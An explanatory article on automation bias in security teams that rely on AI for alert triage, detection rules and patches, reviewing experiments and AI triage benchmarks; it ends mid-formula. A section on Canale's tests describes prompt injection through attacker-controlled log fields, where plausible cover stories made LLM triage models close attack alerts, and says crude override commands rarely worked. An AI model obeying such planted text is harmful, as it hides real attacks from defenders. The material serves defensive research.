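# Automation bias in security teams that rely on AI-generated defensive tools

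## What is automation bias, and what do security teams now let AI write?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first studied it mainly among pilots, and later in hospitals and control rooms. Computer security is a newer case. Security teams now let AI systems decide whether an alarm indicates a real attack, write the rules that raise alarms, and repair flawed code. They expect a person to check the results. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

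The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as when an engineer accepts a repair that does not fix the flaw. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as an attack in an alert that the AI closed. A wrong verdict of "harmless", or false assurance, could count as either, since the analyst who accepts it follows bad advice and also misses an attack. It makes more sense as an omission error, because the harm comes from something nobody looked at.

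Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means monitoring a usually reliable system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Security teams work under these conditions on most shifts.

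Overtrust and over-reliance are different. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Overtrust is believing an aid to be more reliable than it is, while over-reliance is acting on its output with less checking than its reliability calls for. An analyst with forty alerts left and an hour to go may doubt the AI but accept its verdicts anyway, which is over-reliance without overtrust. A course on the limits of AI would do little to help that analyst.

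People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a good aid. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", terms that researchers still use. Lee and See describe a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

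Automation bias concerns how people use a tool, not how good the tool is or how well the person and tool perform together. People can check an excellent tool's output poorly and may still do better with it than they would alone. A missed attack is evidence of bias only if the analyst would have caught it without the AI, so measuring the bias requires a comparison with people who work unaided.

### Two working days

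A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Hubbard (2026), writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides a SOC's work into collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to real threats.

Laptops, servers and login systems send their logs to a central searchable store called a SIEM (security information and event management system). Detection rules are written conditions that raise an alert when logged activity matches them, for example when one account logs in from two distant countries within an hour. When that rule raises an alert, an analyst does alert triage, which means deciding whether the alert is a real attack, is harmless, or needs investigation. To decide, the analyst searches the logs. If the second login came through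 the company's own private network, which makes staff appear to be abroad, the alert is harmless. If the account started forwarding its mail to an unknown address a minute later, a more senior colleague takes over, locks the account and looks for other victims. A security engineer may later change the rule to ignore the private network, which prevents similar false alarms but also means the rule can miss an attacker on that network.

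Security teams often receive more alerts than they can investigate. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper with a corporate sponsor, gives the example of a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigation tools, in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every one. Both figures come from sources with commercial interests, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But they suggest that without an AI verdict, an alert would often get no verdict at all, rather than a careful human one.

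A vulnerability-fixing team works on software rather than live attacks. It repairs vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a researcher reports one in a program that opens image files. Each file states the length of its data, and the program uses that number without checking it, so a file with a false number makes the program write past the end of the memory it has set aside. The researcher attaches a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that demonstrates a vulnerability by triggering it. In this case, the PoC is a small image that crashes the program.

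An engineer runs the PoC to confirm the report, traces the crash to a line of code, and searches for the same mistake elsewhere. The engineer then writes a patch, a code change meant to remove the flaw. In this case, the patch compares the stated length with the space available. The engineer runs the PoC again to check that it no longer causes a crash, then runs the program's ordinary tests. A colleague reviews the change and merges it into the product's code.

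A PoC shows only one route to a flaw. A patch that rejects only the image used in the PoC would stop the crash and pass the tests, but an attacker could still use a slightly different image. Such a patch is semantically incorrect, meaning that it passes the automated checks but leaves the flaw in place or breaks intended behaviour.

### What the AI writes

AI is now used in both jobs. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 people who work in security operations and found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% had made the tools part of a defined workflow, while 43% used them outside one, often with no agreed way to validate the output. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners and found that, beyond alert verdicts, LLMs helped with incident reports, log searches, detection rules and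 scripts. Vulnerability teams also use AI for patches and for code audits, in which it searches a program for flaws.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes an experimental system that shows the steps of an AI investigation clearly. A fixed query first summarizes the network log around the alert, giving the number of events and alerts and the most frequent addresses. One LLM call uses this overview to choose further searches. It can pick up to four from a prepared list and write one database query, and it always includes a keyword search of the plain-text logs. A second call summarizes the results. A third call receives only that summary and either returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case back for another round. A log line left out of the summary therefore cannot affect the verdict, and an analyst who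 reads only the summary and the verdict will not see it either.

Some products handle certain cases without an analyst's review. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes one that closes the suspicious emails it classes as harmless and leaves analysts to review only those it classes as malicious. The organisation, rather than the individual analyst, decides to rely on the tool for the closed emails, so an analyst's bias or vigilance can't affect how they are handled.

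The two kinds of error look different for each kind of work:

| AI-generated work | Commission error | Omission error |
|---|---|---|
| Alert verdict | The analyst accepts a wrong "malicious" verdict and takes a healthy server offline. | The AI closes an alert about a real attack, and nobody opens it. |
| Investigation summary | The analyst rebuilds the wrong machine because the summary names it as the source. | The summary leaves out a second stolen account, and the analyst does not look for one. |
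| Log query | The query covers the wrong dates, and the analyst blames a user for someone else's activity. | The query searches the wrong log and finds nothing, and the analyst concludes that nothing happened. |
| Detection rule | The engineer deploys a rule that blocks the nightly backup. | The rule covers only one form of an attack, and the team believes it covers them all. |
| Script (a short program that automates a chore) | The engineer runs a clean-up script that deletes logs the team needs. | An inventory script skips some servers without warning, and nobody checks them. |
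| Code audit | The developer rewrites sound code to cure a flaw that does not exist. | The audit reports no flaw in a file, and the reviewer skips it. |
| Patch | The reviewer merges a patch that stops the PoC but leaves the flaw. | The patch repairs one of two places with the same flaw, and the reviewer does not search for the other. |

AI-written log queries deserve more attention than they get because an empty search result looks like evidence that no attack happened. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examined five AI approaches to triage on the same alerts, which included 225 real attacks. Depending on the approach, at least one search came back empty in 97 to 208 of the attack investigations. When an investigation retrieved no records at all, the AI often dismissed the attack.

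### Miss rate, precision and base rate

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts and 100 of them are real attacks. The share of real attacks, here 1%, is the base rate. It is an assumption for the sake of the example. For the AI's error rates there are measured figures: in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, an agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks and flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases. At those rates the SOC's 10,000 alerts would divide like this:

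| | AI flags it | AI closes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Harmless | 2,638 | 7,262 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,735 | 7,265 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real attacks that the AI fails to flag (3 in 100). Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags (97%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless alerts that it flags (2,638 of 9,900, or about 27%). Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks (97 of 2,735, or 3.5%).

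The same agent's precision was 84% on the test. The agent itself is no worse in the SOC, but real attacks make up only 1% of the alerts there, compared with 60% of the test cases, so false alarms far outnumber true ones. Accuracy doesn't help either, because a tool that closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time and miss every attack.

People tend to leave the base rate out when they estimate such odds by intuition, a mistake that goes by the name of the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the point to security in 2000 using Bayes' theorem:

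precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Operators can therefore fall into disuse, or ignoring the detector, through no fault of their own. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that the problem persisted two decades later.

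Axelsson's base rate applies to raw log records. Alerts have passed through detection rules, so the share of real attacks among them should be higher, though few teams can say by how much. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that defenders may have to estimate the base rate of attacks they do not know about.

The formula also gives the chance that a "harmless" verdict is correct, and this matters more for automation bias. Axelsson noted that when attacks are this rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detector's recall. In the example above, the AI's "harmless" verdicts are right 99.96% of the time. If the AI missed 50 of the 100 attacks instead of 3, those verdicts would still be right 99.3% of the time. An analyst who judged the tool by how often its closed alerts turn out to be harmless could hardly tell a very good tool from one that misses half of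 all attacks.

### Why reviewers get so little feedback

Doctors who screen for cancer also look for a few cases among thousands, so rarity alone does not set security apart from the older fields. But a missed tumour usually grows until the patient comes back, and a pilot who follows a faulty instrument tends to find out before the flight is over. These outcomes correct the doctor's or pilot's opinion of the aid, though late and sometimes after terrible harm.

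An intruder that a security tool misses may be actively trying to stay hidden. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of a firm that investigates break-ins, describes espionage groups that go to great lengths to avoid detection. In its 2025 cases, the median time between break-in and discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and this counts only intrusions that somebody discovered. Organisations first found the evidence internally in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers themselves announced it in 14%. The attackers' share was 44% in ransomware cases, where criminals need the victim to know in order to get paid. A SOC is therefore more likely to learn of the conspicuous intrusions its tools missed than the stealthy ones, so a tool that fails to detect stealthy intruders could keep a good reputation for years.

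Unlike engines and tumours, attackers also adapt. Axelsson expected that as detection systems spread, more attacks would target the systems themselves, and warned that an intruder could gradually train a detector that learns "normal" behaviour to accept the intrusion as normal. People can also become used to warning signs, and Axelsson repeats old burglars' advice to tackle the alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A miss rate from last year's attacks is therefore an unreliable guide to next year's, because attackers who learn which alerts an AI tends to close have a strong incentive to make their attacks look like the activity behind those alerts.

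The feedback analysts do get is one-sided, because an employee locked out by a wrong "malicious" verdict calls to complain, while a wrong "harmless" verdict prompts no complaint. Analysts therefore learn to think that the tool flags too much and that the alerts it closes are harmless, whether or not they are. Official statistics do not correct this impression. The number of incidents handled has been the most common SOC metric for ten years running, and Crowley objects that it measures how busy a team is, not whether it caught the right threats.

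Checking a sample of closed alerts can easily miss the attacks among them. In the example, a reviewer who reopened 100 of the 7,265 closed alerts at random would have about a 4% chance of finding any of the three missed attacks. With the far worse tool that misses half of all attacks, the chance is only about even, assuming the reviewer recognises the attack on sight.

A semantically incorrect patch looks the same as a sound one to the engineer who merges it. In both cases, the proof-of-concept exploit no longer works, the tests pass, and the ticket closes. The error shows only if someone later tries another way to exploit the flaw, and an attacker who finds one has no reason to report it.

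## What did experiments on decision aids find?

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the first experiment to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer aid. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had a computer that announced these events and told them which button to press, while the rest had only the gauges and the map.

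Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, 100 events called for a response. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students who had the computer knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by checking another part of the screen. They still missed 41% of the events that the computer failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

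According to the paper's abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones. That holds for the events on which the computer failed. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, also gives the scores for all 100 events, and on these the aided students did better:

| Events | Number | Correct with the computer | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
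| Computer stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Computer gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other scores from the total. It is unsurprisingly high, because nobody had misdirected those students.

The aided students gained about 11 events where the computer was right and lost about 6 where it was wrong. If each of the computer's 12 failures had mattered twice as much as an ordinary event, the aid would have hurt the students' overall results. In security the difference is often much larger, since the harm from a missed attack can far outweigh the time an analyst saves on a harmless alert. The experiment found both a strong automation bias and a useful aid, but whether the aid was worth having depends on how much harm its failures do.

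The computer had announced 94% of the events, but students guessed afterwards that it had announced only 81%, so overtrust does not explain the average student's errors. Still, students who thought the computer gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. The strongest link was that students who felt the computer let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. However, students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have fitted their opinions to what they had just done.

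Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. In an experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the individuals. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no significant effect on omission errors.

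### Do professionals make the same mistakes?

Students who take part for course credit have little to lose, but a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. They flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine when the warning display showed a false engine fire message, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

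When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots how they had reached their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. The same could happen in interviews after a security failure, where an analyst may sincerely but wrongly recall that the logs supported the AI's verdict.

The published error rates for these pilots conflict. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes a systematic review, reports that Mosier's group found an omission rate of 55% and a commission rate of 0%. The 0% is probably a mistake, because it is hard to reconcile with the engine shutdowns, which other reviewers also describe.

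The false fire warning test also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many pilots would have shut down the engine without the automated message. Another experiment, which Aviation Today mentions briefly, gives some idea. In that experiment, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the problem shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

### Where the attention goes

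In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed such errors mainly to how people allocate attention. They described complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process. A person with a reliable aid shifts some attention from the raw information to other work, and then lacks the information needed to notice that the aid has failed.

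Commission errors have three explanations. Some people never look at the evidence that contradicts the aid, or look at only part of it. Others see the contradiction and discount it. Still others look directly at the evidence without taking it in. A record showing that an analyst opened the relevant logs therefore rules out only the first explanation.

When someone skips a check on a reliable aid, usually nothing bad happens, so they become more willing to skip the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey called this "learned carelessness". Noticing a failure can interrupt it, because trust then drops sharply and recovers slowly. But a SOC may never learn about the attacks its tools missed, so the carelessness may keep growing.

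*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed studies in which automation bias appeared even among people with a single task, whereas the 2010 review had linked complacency to having several tasks at once. Giving reviewers nothing else to do may therefore not be enough to prevent the bias. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the aid's answers were hard to check. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the finding is tentative. Still, alert triage is much more like diagnosis than monitoring, so an analyst who handles only one alert at a time could well be biased too.

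### How large is the effect?

Goddard screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, mostly from aviation and healthcare. Most of these studies found that aids improved overall performance. To estimate the harm from wrong advice, Goddard pooled four hospital studies. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders.

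Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) when shown a wrong computer output and in 172 of 407 (42%) when not shown one. In the pooled estimate, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

Clinicians made errors in 54% of cases after wrong advice and in 42% without advice. Roughly four in five of the errors made after wrong advice would therefore probably have happened anyway, because the cases were hard. Someone who measured the bias by counting how often people agreed with wrong advice would have got 54%, when the advice had added only about 12 percentage points. A SOC that counts how often its analysts accept the AI's mistakes would overestimate the bias in the same way. Goddard described the pooled result as indicative, and a stronger description isn't justified, because there were only four studies and one of them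 did not really compare advice with no advice.

Four further studies measured the harm differently, by asking people for an answer before and after they saw the advice. People abandoned a correct answer in 6% to 11% of cases. The aids still did more good than harm in the studies for which Goddard reports benefits as well as harm. In one, participants switched to the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%. In another, clinicians' share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though they abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases. None of the four studies had a control group, and some people would presumably have changed their answers on a second look without any advice.

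*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish breast-screening trial that offers a rare test of radiologists working with AI in ordinary practice. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading, and involved 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, the closest thing to a count of misses, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the extra detections did not come with more missed cancers.

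The radiologists may still have been biased, since a good enough tool can make up for some careless checking. But the trial is better evidence of an aid's value than a laboratory test in which researchers choose how often the aid fails. Security teams would struggle to run a similar trial because they have nothing as dependable as later cancer diagnoses to show what was missed.

### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

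People monitor an aid especially badly when it is highly but not perfectly reliable. Goddard cites evidence that they can perform better with a less reliable aid because they keep watching it. However, one study put the minimum reliability for an aid to be worthwhile at about 70%. People also stay more alert when an aid's reliability varies than when it stays constant.

A more accurate tool can leave a security team better off even if its reviewer stops checking, so the reviewer's inattention is not in itself a reason to prefer a worse tool. If an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and its reviewer catches half of the errors, five remain. With a better model that is wrong only once, one error remains even if the reviewer has stopped checking. However, the organisation can no longer count on the reviewer if the model later gets worse or an attacker learns how to fool it.

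Time pressure generally worsens automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, it strengthened anchoring, the pull of a suggested answer on a person's own estimate. Task difficulty has less consistent effects. Goddard reports that complex tasks usually increase reliance on an aid, but that in one study harder trials made people inspect the data more closely and perform better. Hard cases may prompt closer inspection when there is time for it, but there often isn't enough time on a busy shift.

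Expertise only partly protects people from automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly, respectively.

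These drops overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. An experiment with 223 health professionals also measured their accuracy without AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Experts can also rely on an aid too little. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, more experienced participants relied less on the AI, which protected them from its mistakes but could lead them to neglect its good advice. Beginners are more easily misled, but they often have the most to gain from an aid. A SOC that restricted its AI to senior analysts would therefore reduce the bias but might lose much of the benefit.

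The source of the advice may matter less than the term "automation bias" suggests. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly under either label. If that is typical, reading a mistaken summary before opening the logs would mislead an analyst about as much whether a colleague or an AI wrote it.

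The effort needed to check an aid's answers seems particularly important for security. Several reviews conclude that people defer more to an aid as its answers become harder to verify. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

By this standard, an AI's "harmless" verdict is hard to check. A "malicious" verdict usually points to something specific that the analyst can examine, such as a suspicious login. To test a "harmless" verdict, the analyst has to search for whatever the AI might have overlooked, which is most of the original investigation. The same is true of a code audit that reports no flaws. Even a conscientious reviewer is therefore likely to check less for omission errors than for commission errors.

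### Wrong advice from language models

The aids in the older experiments mostly produced short messages or marks on an image, while a language model writes fluent paragraphs, gives reasons and cites sources. Recent trials with doctors suggest that the same effects occur with language models, and that the added material can make wrong advice more convincing.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer 35% of the time. This second situation was uncommon, so the true rate of abandonment could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth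 to a half.

Citations made a large difference. The physicians judged whether each source that the model cited supported its answer:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and gave in to the model's wrong answer | 8% | 65% |

Without a supporting citation, physicians were about four times as likely to accept correct advice as to give in to wrong advice. With one, they accepted both at fairly similar rates. The cause is uncertain for two reasons. Physicians whom the model had already persuaded may have read the source generously. Answers with supporting citations may also have been right more often, which would make it reasonable to give them more weight. Even so, 65% is high, and AI investigation tools that quote log lines in support of their verdicts could have a similar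 effect, because a real log line can support a false conclusion.

Showing the model's reasoning does not reliably prevent automation bias either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, published in October 2025, physicians saw a model's response and revised their answer, then saw the model's reasoning and revised it again. After biased responses, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The odds ratios were about 46 and 54, but the confidence intervals ran from about 6 to several thousand, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, since a physician who was right and ignored the model would count as unchanged. The physicians gave the biased responses worse ratings, so at least some of them noticed that something was wrong.

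In another trial that Sánchez reviewed, physicians trained in how AI works still followed a model's wrong advice. Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm in this field comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and considers it unknown how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

Disuse recurs as well. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet physicians with access to it gained almost nothing. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later experiment in which AI help improved diagnosis, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians working with the AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

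These trials tested doctors on written cases, so they didn't involve security staff or real patients. They still suggest that adding a human reviewer to a strong model won't necessarily improve its answers. The reviewer has to reject the model's mistakes without rejecting its correct answers, and physicians in the citation study found it hard to tell the two apart.

### When is it rational to skip the check?

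Some of what looks like bias may be a sensible use of time. A check has a cost, and most checks on a good aid find nothing. For someone who wants to minimise the total loss, checking pays only if

chance the aid is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check catches half of its errors, each caught error saves the equivalent of 1,000 minutes of work, and a check takes 15 minutes. The expected gain from a check is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 minutes, which is less than the time it takes, so it is reasonable to skip it. Checking would save time on average if the AI were wrong more than 3% of the time, or if each caught error saved more than 1,500 minutes. The gain is slightly smaller if reviewers sometimes overturn correct answers.

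The rule makes checking harder to justify for the SOC with 10,000 alerts, where the AI closed 7,265 and three of those were real attacks. At ten minutes each, checking every closed alert would take about 1,200 hours. If the checks caught half of the missed attacks, the SOC would spend about 800 hours for each one it found. That might be worth it for an attack that would have shut down a hospital, but not for a stolen password that somebody would have reset the next day. If the AI instead missed 50 of the 100 attacks, the time would fall to about 49 hours for each attack found, and checking would be much easier to justify. The rule is sound, but it depends on an error rate that the SOC may not know, since the two tools look almost the same to the analysts who use them.

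A team that never checks will not learn how often the AI is wrong either. The rule leaves out this benefit of checking. Even a check that finds nothing adds evidence about the error rate, so some checking is worthwhile even when the expected gain from any single check is negative.

The rule can also produce different results for the analyst and the organisation, because the analyst spends the 15 minutes while the organisation suffers most of the loss from a missed attack. If managers judge analysts by the number of alerts they close, an analyst can rationally skip checks that would benefit the organisation. Training on automation bias would do little good in that case, because the analyst's reasoning is not at fault.

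Many of the findings that researchers describe as bias fit this rule. People check less when the aid has been reliable, when they are short of time and when checking is difficult. In each case, either the expected benefit of checking is smaller or checking is harder. Even the students in the flight simulator had some excuse for not checking. Those without the computer had to find all 100 events themselves, while those with it needed their own vigilance for only 12, had a demanding joystick task, and lost nothing if they failed.

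The pilots' behavior is harder to excuse, because the other fire indicators were available and, by their own account, the message alone did not justify shutting down an engine. People who skip a check on purpose normally know they skipped it, so the false memories of supporting cues suggest something other than a deliberate choice to save effort. Looking at contradictory evidence without taking it in does not fit the rule either, because the person has already made the effort to check and gained nothing from it.

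Abandoning a correct answer after seeing an AI's advice does not by itself show automation bias. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, a doctor who cannot tell which of them is wrong does best to defer whenever they disagree, even though this sometimes means giving up a correct answer. To show bias, a study would have to find that people defer more than the relative accuracy of the person and the AI justifies.

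Researchers could run a better test by giving analysts the same AI verdicts and varying one term of the rule at a time, either the loss from a missed attack, the AI's error rate or the time a check takes. They could also ask the analysts beforehand how often they expect the AI to be wrong. In the example above, raising the loss from 1,000 to 10,000 minutes would make a 15-minute check worth 100 minutes, so someone who was economising sensibly would start to check. Cutting the check to one minute should have the same effect. An analyst might keep skipping checks because they think the error rate is 0.05% when it is 2%, and accurate figures might correct that belief. But an analyst who knows the true rate, would bear the loss personally and still skips a one-minute check is showing bias in the strict sense, and better figures are unlikely to help.

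## How often do AI alert triage and AI-written detection rules miss attacks?

Whether an AI's verdict is worth checking depends largely on how often the AI is wrong, which varies widely across published tests of alert triage. The AI wrongly dismissed almost no attacks in some tests and up to 44% of them in one. The tests used different attacks and counted misses differently, so it helps to know where in the process an attack can be missed.

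### Where triage loses attacks

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, followed simulated attacks from the first log entry to the analyst's queue. Canale based the simulated organisation on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure and gave it 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 log sources. The simulator produced 26 types of attack, including stolen logins, abuse of emergency access and theft of AI model weights. It also produced harmless activity that resembled attacks, such as incident response and nightly backups. The main triage test covered two days, and 73 attacks counted towards the score.

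An event produces a signal only if it matches a rule or looks unusual for the person or machine involved. About 422,500 events a day produced 4,732 signals. Later steps can't detect an attack that produces no signal.

The system then has to turn signals into alerts. Canale's system kept a risk score for each person, device and service, and raised an alert when a score passed a threshold, which happened about 85 times a day. Each signal raised the score, although signals that fired often raised it less. The score also halved every six hours, so an attacker who waited long enough between steps could stay below the threshold. By this point 34 of the 73 attacks had no alert, so the language model never judged them.

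Next, the model receives context, which in this test was the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the employee's role and usual hours. For 6 of the 65 alerts that contained evidence of a scored attack, none of that evidence was among the events the model received. When Canale withheld the background from the weaker of two models, the share of attacks that still reached an analyst fell from 30% to 21%. In systems where the model runs its own searches, a badly written search can also miss the attack, as the empty results in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* showed.

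Finally, the model gives a verdict and a confidence score, and a fixed rule determines what happens to the alert. Here, a "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert, and all other alerts went to a person, who could still dismiss them.

### What the language models closed

Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the much stronger Gemini 4, which ran at a low reasoning setting:

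| Triage | False alarms per day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert | Attacks that reached an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – | 39 of 73 (53%) |
| Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 22 of 73 (30%) |
| Flash-Lite with a stricter closing rule | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 27 of 73 (37%) |
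| Gemini 4, running its own searches | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 | 30 of 73 (41%) |

With the ordinary closing rule, both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack. Recall over all 73 attacks fell from 0.53 to between 0.30 and 0.37. The variants that missed fewer attacks let more false alarms through.

Wrongly closing an alert does not always mean missing the attack, because one attack can raise several alerts. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 21 alerts but missed only 12 attacks. A SOC that audits closed alerts one at a time should also check whether another alert about the same attack stayed open.

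More attacks were lost before the model saw them (34) than afterwards (12 to 17). Only the later losses can be attributed to the model, since the earlier ones would have happened without it. Even the later figure may overstate the model's harm, because without it analysts would have had about 33 false alarms a day to work through and might have missed some of the same attacks.

The models cited only events that appeared in the material they received, so an analyst who only checks that the cited log entries exist would not catch a mistaken verdict. On real attacks, 56% to 68% of the events they cited belonged to the attack.

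Attackers can also influence the verdict. Canale had another AI write text into fields that an attacker controls, such as a program's file path, and revise it after seeing each verdict. Among attacks that Flash-Lite had not already closed, this worked 56% of the time within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it worked 17% of the time within four. The most successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the engineering team had approved a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions, which Canale tested separately, rarely worked. A filter that looks for such commands would miss the cover stories, which read like ordinary workplace notes.

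### Limiting what the model can close

Canale's best system sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close the rest only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. It also used better detection, in which a suspicious event also raised the risk scores of connected people and machines.

Across three simulated runs, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those would have reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdicts. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new runs, Gemini 4 missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

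The system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had held back from tuning.

Training can make a model too ready to close alerts. Canale trained a small open model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to a person earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, the expected rewards are:

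closing: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

sending to a person: 0.5*p*

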